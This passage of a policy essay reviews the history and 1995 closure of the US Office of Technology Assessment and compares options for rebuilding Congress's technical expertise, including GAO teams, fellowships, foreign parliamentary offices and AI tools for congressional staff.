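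The critics had a fair complaint about procedure. Carter wrote the background paper alone, as a contractor, and OTA published it without the usual advisory panel or comments from interested groups. But even Heritage thought OTA's quality controls were generally as careful as those of other congressional agencies.

OTA followed its normal process for a second report in 1985, which was more balanced but still gave supporters of the programme little hope. A third, in 1988, concluded that the system could at best destroy "a modest fraction" of incoming Soviet missiles. Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, called OTA's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted". Following the normal process hadn't calmed the critics, so they probably objected to OTA's conclusion as well as to how it had reached it.

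Keiper writes that the 1988 report gave Democrats arguments for scaling back the missile defence programme. This is weaker evidence of influence than the polygraph study provides, because many Democrats opposed the programme anyway. No member of Congress is on record saying that OTA changed their mind about missile defence, as Horton was about polygraphs.

### Neutrality as a way to survive

OTA refused to make recommendations partly to protect itself. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), Bimber argues that an institution's structure shapes how its experts behave. A president's adviser does well by supporting the president's policies, but OTA worked for rival politicians in both parties, any of whom might turn against it, so it was safest not to take sides.

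OTA's history fits this account fairly well. It was in most danger in the 1970s, when some of its staff owed their jobs to particular politicians, and its reputation recovered after Peterson ended such appointments. In 1991 a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible, largely because it avoided "taking firm stands on policy issues" (quoted in *The Political Economy of Expertise*, Cato Unbound, 2019).

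Four years later Congress closed the office anyway. Bimber argues that this was partly because OTA's contribution was less "formalized or institutionalized" than that of the other congressional agencies. The Congressional Budget Office's cost estimates are a regular part of passing a bill, and any member can ask the Congressional Research Service for a briefing. Neutrality had helped OTA avoid enemies, but a committee could write a law on lasers or drug prices without reading an OTA report.

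### The 1995 closure

Republicans won control of both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut what Congress spent on itself. Closing OTA would save only about $22 million a year, roughly 1 percent of Congress's own budget, but abolishing a whole agency would show that they were serious.

Ron Packard, the California Republican in charge of the House spending bill that covered OTA, called its work good but argued that other agencies did "very much the same thing". OTA's defenders replied that those agencies lacked the necessary staff. In a speech quoted in *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), Senator Charles Grassley, an Iowa Republican on OTA's board, said that 58 percent of its staff had doctorates, compared with 4 percent at the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office). The National Academy of Sciences could do technical studies, but its panels normally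 had to agree on a recommendation, so members of Congress got one answer instead of a range of choices.

Critics had a stronger case when they said OTA was too slow. Robert Walker, a Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House Science Committee and had been one of the six dissenters on polygraphs, complained that reports often arrived after Congress had made its decisions. Former staff answered that they worked on "termites in the basement" problems rather than emergencies. This is a reasonable defence of a two-year study of nuclear waste, a problem that lasts much longer than the study, but it is less convincing for a technology that changes a lot in two years. However, OTA had finished the polygraph study quickly when its task was narrow.

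Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, thought members should talk to scientists directly, which would work for members who knew which scientists to call and could tell when a scientist was exaggerating.

Many leading Republicans also thought OTA was too liberal, though they rarely said so in public, according to Keiper. Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked there, told Duffany that OTA got into trouble partly because of its work on missile defence. It is hard to blame that work alone, because Congress raised OTA's staff cap for the financial year that began six months after Carter's paper, and OTA's inflation-adjusted budget peaked in 1992. Resentment may have left OTA with fewer supporters in 1995, but its critics gained control of Congress only through an election.

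Amo Houghton, a New York Republican who chaired OTA's board, proposed shrinking the office instead of closing it. His plan would have cut its budget to $15 million, removed 50 of its 190 jobs and moved the rest into the Congressional Research Service. The House narrowly adopted a version of this plan in June, according to The Scientist's *OTA, Fighting For Its Life In Congress, Draws From Both Sides*. The Congressional Research Service's history states that Houghton's amendment failed, but it also quotes a Senate committee report confirming that the House had adopted such an amendment. The Senate committee rejected the merger because it would "substantially harm" the Congressional Research Service.

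Senate attempts to save OTA fell "a few votes short", as Kennedy put it in a letter reproduced in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996). OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Congress never repealed the 1972 law, so it could restart the office just by funding it, and supporters have repeatedly asked Congress to do so.

The structure that kept OTA neutral may also have made it vulnerable. It worked mainly for committee chairs, and the House chairs had all been Democrats since the 1950s. Most ordinary members had little to do with it, and the many newly elected Republicans barely knew it existed.

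### What changed after it closed

The members of Congress who had fought hardest to keep OTA made large claims for it. Kennedy said it had saved the government its cost many times over. Houghton told the House that its studies in the late 1980s had made clear that the collapse of centrally planned economies was inevitable, when very few people were saying so.

A few of OTA's effects have better support. Keiper lists laws that followed particular OTA reports, on subjects including polygraphs, trucking and preventive healthcare. In 1994 OTA studied the Social Security Administration's plan to spend more than $1 billion on computers. It found the plan sound but too vague about how the computers would improve service, and Congress used options from the report to save several hundred million dollars. If that figure is right, the savings would cover more than a decade of OTA's budget. But the GAO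 had already found problems with the plan, so Congress might have saved some of the money without OTA's report.

Other effects would not show up in laws. A former employee told Keiper that sometimes the useful result of a report was that Congress did nothing.

Showing that losing OTA made laws worse is harder still. Republicans also cut committee staff budgets in 1995, the year they took control of both chambers, so any later decline in the quality of technical laws could have come from any of these three changes. Comparing committees that had often used OTA with those that rarely did would help separate the effects. For example, researchers could check whether the heavy users began to take more of their text from industry drafts, as one would expect if information from lobbyists had replaced OTA's.

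After OTA closed, members of Congress at first asked the National Academies for more studies, but the requests soon fell back to their earlier level, according to one analysis that the Congressional Research Service cites. In 2001, Senator Orrin Hatch relied on a paediatrician he knew and a cancer researcher at the same university when he had to take a position on embryonic stem cell research. After the anthrax attacks that year, congressional staff looked for OTA's old reports on weapons of mass destruction.

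Some of the best-known stories about Congress's ignorance don't support the case for OTA. One congressman wanted to cut the National Science Foundation's budget because he thought it was paying for cash machines. A colleague with a physics doctorate explained that the "ATMs" were a way of sending data across networks. Keiper points out that OTA probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake.

Polygraph policy offers the closest thing to a comparison of Congress with and without OTA. In 1983 the committee asked OTA for the evidence before deciding what to recommend. In 1999 Congress ordered polygraph screening at the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, and a year later it extended the programme to about 20,000 employees. It did not ask the National Academy of Sciences to review the evidence until 2001, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The Academy's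 2003 report questioned the scientific basis for screening, much as OTA had 20 years earlier. In 2006 the department stopped testing employees unless it had a specific reason, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2009).

Congress ordered the screening in 1999 even though OTA's 1983 study was still available. Congress might have consulted a working OTA first and spared thousands of people an unreliable test, but members worried about nuclear secrets may have wanted the tests whatever the research showed, as the six dissenters had in 1983.

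## Proposals to rebuild technical expertise in legislatures

Congress has more reason to want its own experts now than it had in 1995, partly because of the Supreme Court. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of the law, and its "major questions" doctrine bars agencies from making major policy choices that Congress has not clearly authorised. Both push technical decisions back towards legislators. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, the Court also ended Congress's power to protect the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president, so members of Congress have fewer sources of technical advice from people the president can't fire. Caputo (2026) argues in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* that the Court is trying to make government more accountable, but that this makes it less competent.

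Companies are ready to supply the expertise that legislatures lack. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) reports that lobbyists for AI companies have been circulating draft bills. One would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. To judge whether that rule would ever apply, an aide would need to know how well tests can predict such harm.

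There are several ways to give Congress more expertise of its own.

| Option | Yearly cost | Time to get an answer | Who controls it | Who may request work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) | $45–100 million | About 18 months for a full study | A board of 12 members, half from each party | Committee chairs, the board and the director |
| Enlarge the technology team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Part of the GAO's $812 million | Often a year or more | The head of the GAO, a presidential appointee | Mainly committees |
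| Two specialists per committee | About $13 million in salaries | Hours or days | Each party's committee leaders | That committee |
| An office for analysing regulation | About $16 million for 50 staff | Weeks or months | Congress | Undecided |
| Outside fellowships | Little or nothing to Congress | Hours or days | The host office, though others pay | The host office |

### Refunding the Office of Technology Assessment

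Congress could fund the Office of Technology Assessment again without passing a new law to establish it, because the 1972 act that created it is still in force. In *Revive the Office of Technology Assessment*, Kinzler (2026) urges Democrats to restore the funding when they take over in January.

OTA's last budget was about $45 million in today's money. Zach Graves, who has been proposing versions of a new office since 2018, told Transformer that an equivalent would now cost close to $100 million. Salaries for technical specialists have risen faster than prices, which may explain much of the difference. Even $100 million is only about 1.4 percent of the $7.1 billion that Congress spent on itself and its agencies in fiscal 2026, a total from the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026).

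Congress could also start the office small and build it up over time, according to the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Revive the Office of Technology Assessment*. Campaigners have asked for far less than $45 million. Behrens (2019) reports in *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise* that the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million to reopen the office in May 2019. At OTA's old cost per permanent employee, about $315,000 in today's money, $6 million would pay for 19 people.

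Senate appropriators offered no money to revive the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), saying they were waiting for a study that Congress had requested from the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises on how to run government. *Study Complicates Campaign to Revive Congressional Technology Office* (Thomas, 2019) describes the Academy panel's report, which came out in November 2019. The panel thought OTA would be a strong source of advice but hard to re-establish, and open to the same political attacks that had closed it. It preferred to strengthen the Government Accountability Office and the Congressional Research Service, hire science advisers for committees, and create a small office under a congressional science and technology adviser.

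Yuri Beckelman, an aide to Mark Takano, the California Democrat who leads the House campaign to revive OTA, replied that it was not the panel's place to decide what Congress could defend. He called the adviser's office "much less defendable" than OTA, whose board included members of both parties. Congress closed OTA in 1995 despite that board, though his point is fair about boards in general. The spending law for fiscal 2020 left the office unfunded.

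Reopening OTA under the old law would also restore that law's limits on who could request a study. *New Bipartisan Bill Seeks to Revive, Improve Office of Technology Assessment* (Martin, 2019) describes a bill that would have let every member of Congress request one. Democrat Mazie Hirono and Republican Thom Tillis sponsored it in the Senate.

The latest bill, H.R. 10946, would create a Congressional Office of Technology in OTA's place. Four Democrats and the Republican Jay Obernolte, who also co-wrote the FRONTIER Act on AI, introduced it on 29 October 2026, according to U.S. Representative Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026). The office would have to answer questions within two weeks and could borrow scientists and engineers from universities, companies or research groups for up to a year. Will's *Another bipartisan push to reboot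 Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (2026) reports that the bill specifies no funding and that similar bills failed in earlier Congresses. Congress has until 3 January to pass both this bill and the FRONTIER Act.

For someone negotiating an amendment, a two-week answer is much more useful than an 18-month study. But two weeks leave no time for the panels and outside reviews that made OTA's reports credible to both parties. The office would probably have to do both kinds of work and say which was which. Engineers on leave from AI companies would also bring the conflicts of interest that the UK's AI Security Institute has to manage.

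Some supporters want a revived OTA to investigate as well as advise. Liberal Currents' *Congress Needs Its Tech Experts Back* proposes that the office examine what Elon Musk's cost-cutting team did with federal computer systems. This would give the office important work from the start, and it could have experienced staff too, because thousands of former federal employees with the right skills are available to hire. But an office that began by investigating a Republican administration would have few Republican defenders the next time that party controlled Congress.

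### The technology team at the Government Accountability Office

Enlarging the technology assessment team at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) is the easiest option, since the team already exists. The GAO began doing technology assessments in 2002 at Congress's request and formed the team in 2019. The GAO planned for the team to grow to as many as 140 staff if Congress asked for enough work, and it now has more than 100. Any member can ask the GAO for a study, but it gives priority to studies required by law and requests from committee leaders.

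Takano and Sean Casten, an Illinois Democrat, argued in 2019 that the team could not replace OTA: "CRS summarizes; GAO evaluates; and the OTA anticipates." Some people the Academy's panel interviewed doubted that the GAO's "audit culture" suited studies of technologies that hardly exist yet, but the panel thought the GAO could learn to do them.

Graves and Schuman (2020), in *Science, Technology, and Democracy*, propose dividing the work between the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and a small separate office. The GAO would study technology that federal programmes fund or buy, and the other office would look ahead at new technologies. For AI, the GAO could check whether a system bought by an agency worked properly, while the other office studied the possible effects of rules for the most advanced models. The division is sensible, but Congress would have to fund two bodies when it has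 struggled to fund one.

The GAO team's budget depends on disputes unrelated to technology. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a 49 percent cut to the GAO, according to CSRL's *OTA*, a collection of documents from a group campaigning to bring back the Office of Technology Assessment. The GAO had angered Republicans by accusing the Trump administration of breaking budget laws. The cut did not become law, and the GAO kept a budget of about $812 million for fiscal 2026.

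The House Appropriations Committee tried again in May 2026 to cut the GAO's budget, this time by 25 percent. It rejected an amendment to give the GAO more money by 33 votes to 27, and another to transfer unspent money from the White House budget office by 34 to 27. The committee's *Full Committee Votes* (2026) records that both votes split exactly along party lines. Heller's *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (2026) reports that Senate Republicans, who did not want to repeat the fight, proposed $860 million for the GAO in November, a rise of nearly 6 percent. The compromise bill of 8 December contains $861 million.

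The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has survived two attempts to cut it, both times because the Senate disagreed with the House. A technology team inside a large agency is harder to abolish than the Office of Technology Assessment was, since closing it would not make headlines. But it is easier to damage by accident, because a 49 percent cut to GAO would have fallen on the team's engineers even though nobody in Congress had complained about their work.

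The president also has a say in who runs the GAO, nominating its head, the comptroller general, for Senate confirmation. OTA's director, by contrast, answered only to members of Congress. The GAO has had no permanent head since Gene Dodaro retired in 2025, and Republicans are trying to confirm a successor before Democrats take over. The December bill would let Congress choose the librarian of Congress, whose institution houses the Congressional Research Service, but Nehls points out that it doesn't do the same for the comptroller general. A comptroller general loyal to the White House could steer the GAO's technology team away from awkward subjects without changing its budget.

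### Committee specialists and an office for regulation

A specialist on a committee's staff can read an amendment the afternoon it is proposed and sit in on negotiations closed to outsiders. The Academy's panel recommended that committees dealing with technology employ science advisers, much as they employ lawyers.

Giving each party one specialist on every House and Senate standing committee would be cheap. The 36 committees would need 72 specialists, and if each earned about $175,000, as senior professional staff on House committees do, their salaries would total about $12.6 million a year before benefits. The December bill would give House committees nearly $320 million, compared with $216 million in the House's original version. Committee leaders decide how to spend that money, though, and some want more investigators.

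These specialists would work for one party's leaders and could lose their jobs when the leaders changed, so they would not be neutral. That may be an advantage, because members are more likely to believe an unwelcome fact from their own side, and having a specialist on each side makes it harder for either to invent technical claims. The arrangement would help members who aren't on the committee less.

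In July 2026 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up, published a draft bill, the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*. It would create the adviser's office that the Academy's panel had recommended. Any member or committee could ask the office for an assessment, and the office would help committees recruit specialists and lend them its own.

The draft gives the adviser weak protection against dismissal. Either chamber alone could dismiss the adviser by resolution, so a party that controlled only the House could remove someone whose findings it disliked. OTA's board, by contrast, needed votes from both parties. The office could also take unpaid staff, and it would hold monthly briefings with contributions from "leaders in technology industries". Without a rule that critics must contribute too, the briefings would be an information subsidy from industry,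 issued under Congress's name. The panel had wanted an eminent scientist in charge, but the draft restricts the choice to six current employees of the Congressional Research Service and the GAO.

A congressional regulation office would assess the rules that agencies write after Congress passes a law. Agencies estimate the costs and benefits of their own rules, and a White House office reviews the larger ones, but nobody does this routinely for Congress. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute and others have argued for such an office, which could also warn members before a vote that a programme will be hard to run.

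Liberal Currents gives an example from the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Congress offered low-income households help with heat pumps and left the states to manage the money, so each state needed a way to check incomes, possibly 50 different systems. Adding the subsidy to existing rebates for efficient appliances would have been simpler. Someone who knew how such programmes work could have told Congress this in time, although members might have kept the income limit for other reasons.

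At OTA's old cost per employee, an office of 50 people would cost about $16 million a year. It would need economists and people with experience of running programmes more than it would need engineers. It could estimate what an AI audit requirement would cost a start-up, but it couldn't judge whether the audit would catch a dangerous model.

### Fellowships

Fellowships such as TechCongress already put technical people into Congress, and do so faster than any of these plans would. The Horizon Fellowship places specialists in emerging technology in both Congress and federal agencies. The host gains a full member of staff, and outside funders pay most or all of the cost. An engineer who would not take a permanent job at $80,000 may accept a one-year fellowship.

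Critics ask what the funders get in return. Horizon's early money came largely from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz that has spent heavily on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. A charity has priorities even though it does not seek profit, and a fellow who came to Washington through a programme concerned with catastrophic risk may give that subject more attention than, say, AI in hiring.

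The host office limits the problem by choosing its fellow and deciding what the fellow works on. It also knows where the fellow came from, but it doesn't always know where the research behind a lobbyist's briefing came from. Researchers could compare the bills a member sponsors before, during and after a placement to test whether fellows shift the office's agenda.

Other programmes train the staff Congress already has. The Foundation for American Innovation runs a fellowship in AI policy for conservative aides, and co-sponsors a network for senior policymakers that includes trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. These trips help policymakers understand the companies' views but are unlikely to reveal what the companies leave out.

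Kosar generally supports fellowships, especially when they persuade technical people to stay in government, but asks why Congress relies on private money for expertise when "the legislative branch can just hire it itself". Fellows also take their knowledge with them when their short stays end. An office can solve both problems by hiring its fellow permanently, if it can fund the salary.

### Parliamentary offices in Germany and Britain

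Other countries set up their own versions of OTA and have kept them. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, has had an office for technology assessment since 1990. Scientists at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology run it under contract, so its staff don't depend on politicians for their careers. Any Bundestag committee can propose subjects, but the research committee decides what the office studies. A member from each party group helps to oversee the work.

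In April 2023, within six months of ChatGPT's launch, the German office published a study of the chatbot and similar models. It explained how they generate text, how people might use them, particularly in education and research, and what could go wrong. The research committee discussed the study that month at a public session with outside experts. The study gave members of all parties the same starting point for their questions, which is a large part of such an office's purpose. The study's effect on legislation is hard to see, partly because Germany's main AI rules come from the EU's AI Act.

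Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, founded in 1989, serves both houses of Parliament. A board of MPs, peers and outside scientists oversees it. Its best-known products are briefings of about four pages, which outside experts review before publication. Doctoral students on placements of a few months write many of them, which keeps costs low. In December 2023 the office published an explainer on AI that defined the main terms and described how developers build the models, followed in January 2024 by a briefing on policy questions. Any member can use these briefings to prepare for a debate or committee hearing, but that use is hard to trace because few people cite a source for understanding a term correctly.

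The British model addresses two common complaints about OTA, because it is quick and serves every member rather than a few committee chairs. However, its four-page briefings can't cover the evidence on a disputed question as thoroughly as OTA's polygraph study did. The German office can produce studies that thorough, but only on the few subjects its committee chooses.

Neither office has faced the kind of opposition that OTA did. Because ministries draft most bills in both countries, the parliamentary office mainly helps members question ministers, and it rarely hinders companies trying to influence the wording of a law. A similar office in Washington would have more influence and would therefore face more opposition.

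### AI tools for congressional staff

Congressional staff can now also use AI assistants, which were not available in 1995, to summarise documents or draft letters. By late 2025, 150 House members' offices had licences for Microsoft's Copilot, and the House planned to offer licences to every office in January 2026.

Caputo proposes using AI to check the work of federal agencies, whose records are often too long for anyone in Congress to read. When the Environmental Protection Agency tightened its limit on fine particles in the air in 2024, changing that one number took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and ended in a 200-page explanation. A committee aide could ask an AI model working from the full record which assumptions the new number depended on, who had challenged them, and how the agency had replied. The aide could then read those passages and ask the agency better questions.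 Without such help, people who aren't specialists tend to defer to the agency, as Justice John Paul Stevens once admitted he did when he got too confused.

The tools can examine only what an agency has written down and handed over, so they may miss a private meeting in which a company changed an official's mind.

Mistakes by AI models are a smaller problem than they were, but people still have to check the output. Tran and colleagues studied public comments on AI rules and used the AI model Claude Opus 5 to classify 2,714 sources that simpler software couldn't. They accepted only the 1,355 answers in which the model was highly confident, and people classified the rest. They checked 623 of the accepted answers by hand and found that 620 were right. A legislative aide could save a lot of time by working the same way, but one who trusted every answer equally would not know which ones to check.

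AI tools are harder to keep independent, because the companies that Congress is trying to regulate make the best models. Microsoft, for example, lobbies the same offices that use its Copilot. An aide who asks a company's model to assess a bill that would bind that company cannot easily tell whether the answer is slanted. Someone in Congress would have to test for this, and Caputo accepts that AI systems used in oversight would need testing in each field, monitoring and legal safeguards. Congress therefore has a greater need for a few technical staff when it uses these tools, although it needs fewer people to do the reading.

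Congress has spent very little on rebuilding its technical expertise so far. In March 2026 a witness asked House appropriators for a $650,000 fund that would let eight support offices each try at least two competing AI products before committing to one. The December bill would double the House's modernisation budget to $8 million, but Nehls reports that it leaves out the roughly $5 million the Library of Congress wanted for an in-house AI platform to help the Congressional Research Service.

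### Whether lawmakers want neutral advice

None of these options will achieve much if lawmakers would rather hear from people who agree with them. Congress has the power to reopen OTA but has chosen not to for 31 years. The Academy's panel interviewed 127 people for its 2019 report, but the only sitting member of Congress among them was Bill Foster, a physicist who was already campaigning for OTA. Some congressional staff told the panel they were "simply too busy" to talk, although that may reflect the shortage of staff more than a lack of interest.

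The Federation of American Scientists, which supports reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), argues in *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) that OTA closed because too few members of Congress ever used it. The paper argues that advice has to be trustworthy, fair and relevant to the decision at hand, and that improving one of these often makes another worse. In its view, OTA became trusted and fair by working slowly and carefully, but this made its reports less relevant.

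Graves and Schuman note that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) received many more requests than it could handle, even though only a few people could make them. The requests came from committee chairs, not from the ordinary members who voted on its budget. In 1995, a witness from the Heritage Foundation told Congress that OTA did "good work and useful work" but should close anyway.

A study by Furnas and others, cited by Tran and colleagues, gives the objection more support. It found that congressional committees and think tanks aligned with different parties cite largely different scientific papers. Only 5 percent of the papers were cited by both sides.

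That figure is hard to interpret by itself, because two groups can overlap very little without any bias. Suppose there are 1,000 relevant papers and each side picks 100 at random. On average, they will share ten of the 190 papers that at least one side cites, which is also about 5 percent. Committees led by different parties also hold hearings on different subjects. The stronger evidence is that the two sides draw on different bodies of research, which a random choice would not produce.

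Such a split could mean that members look for research to justify decisions they have already made, or that they rely on what their allies supply because nobody gives both sides the same review of the evidence. A neutral office would help members who lack a shared review, but not those who have already decided. The Republicans who split over OTA's polygraph report in 1983 probably included both kinds.

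Spending decisions also suggest that members prefer staff who answer to them personally. The December bill increases funding for House members' offices by more than twice what Graves thinks a new OTA would cost, and Nehls's list of the main increases includes nothing for OTA. Members may want loyalty, or just staff who respond quickly. Many also fear voters, who often assume that Congress already has too many staff, and a new agency is easier to attack than a larger office budget.

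A small office would be a cheap way to test whether members of both parties would use it. With the $6 million that campaigners last asked for, it could take questions from any member and answer them in two weeks. Congress would lose very little if only a few enthusiasts used it in its first year or two. If members of both parties kept sending questions, the office would have the broad support that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) lacked in 1995.
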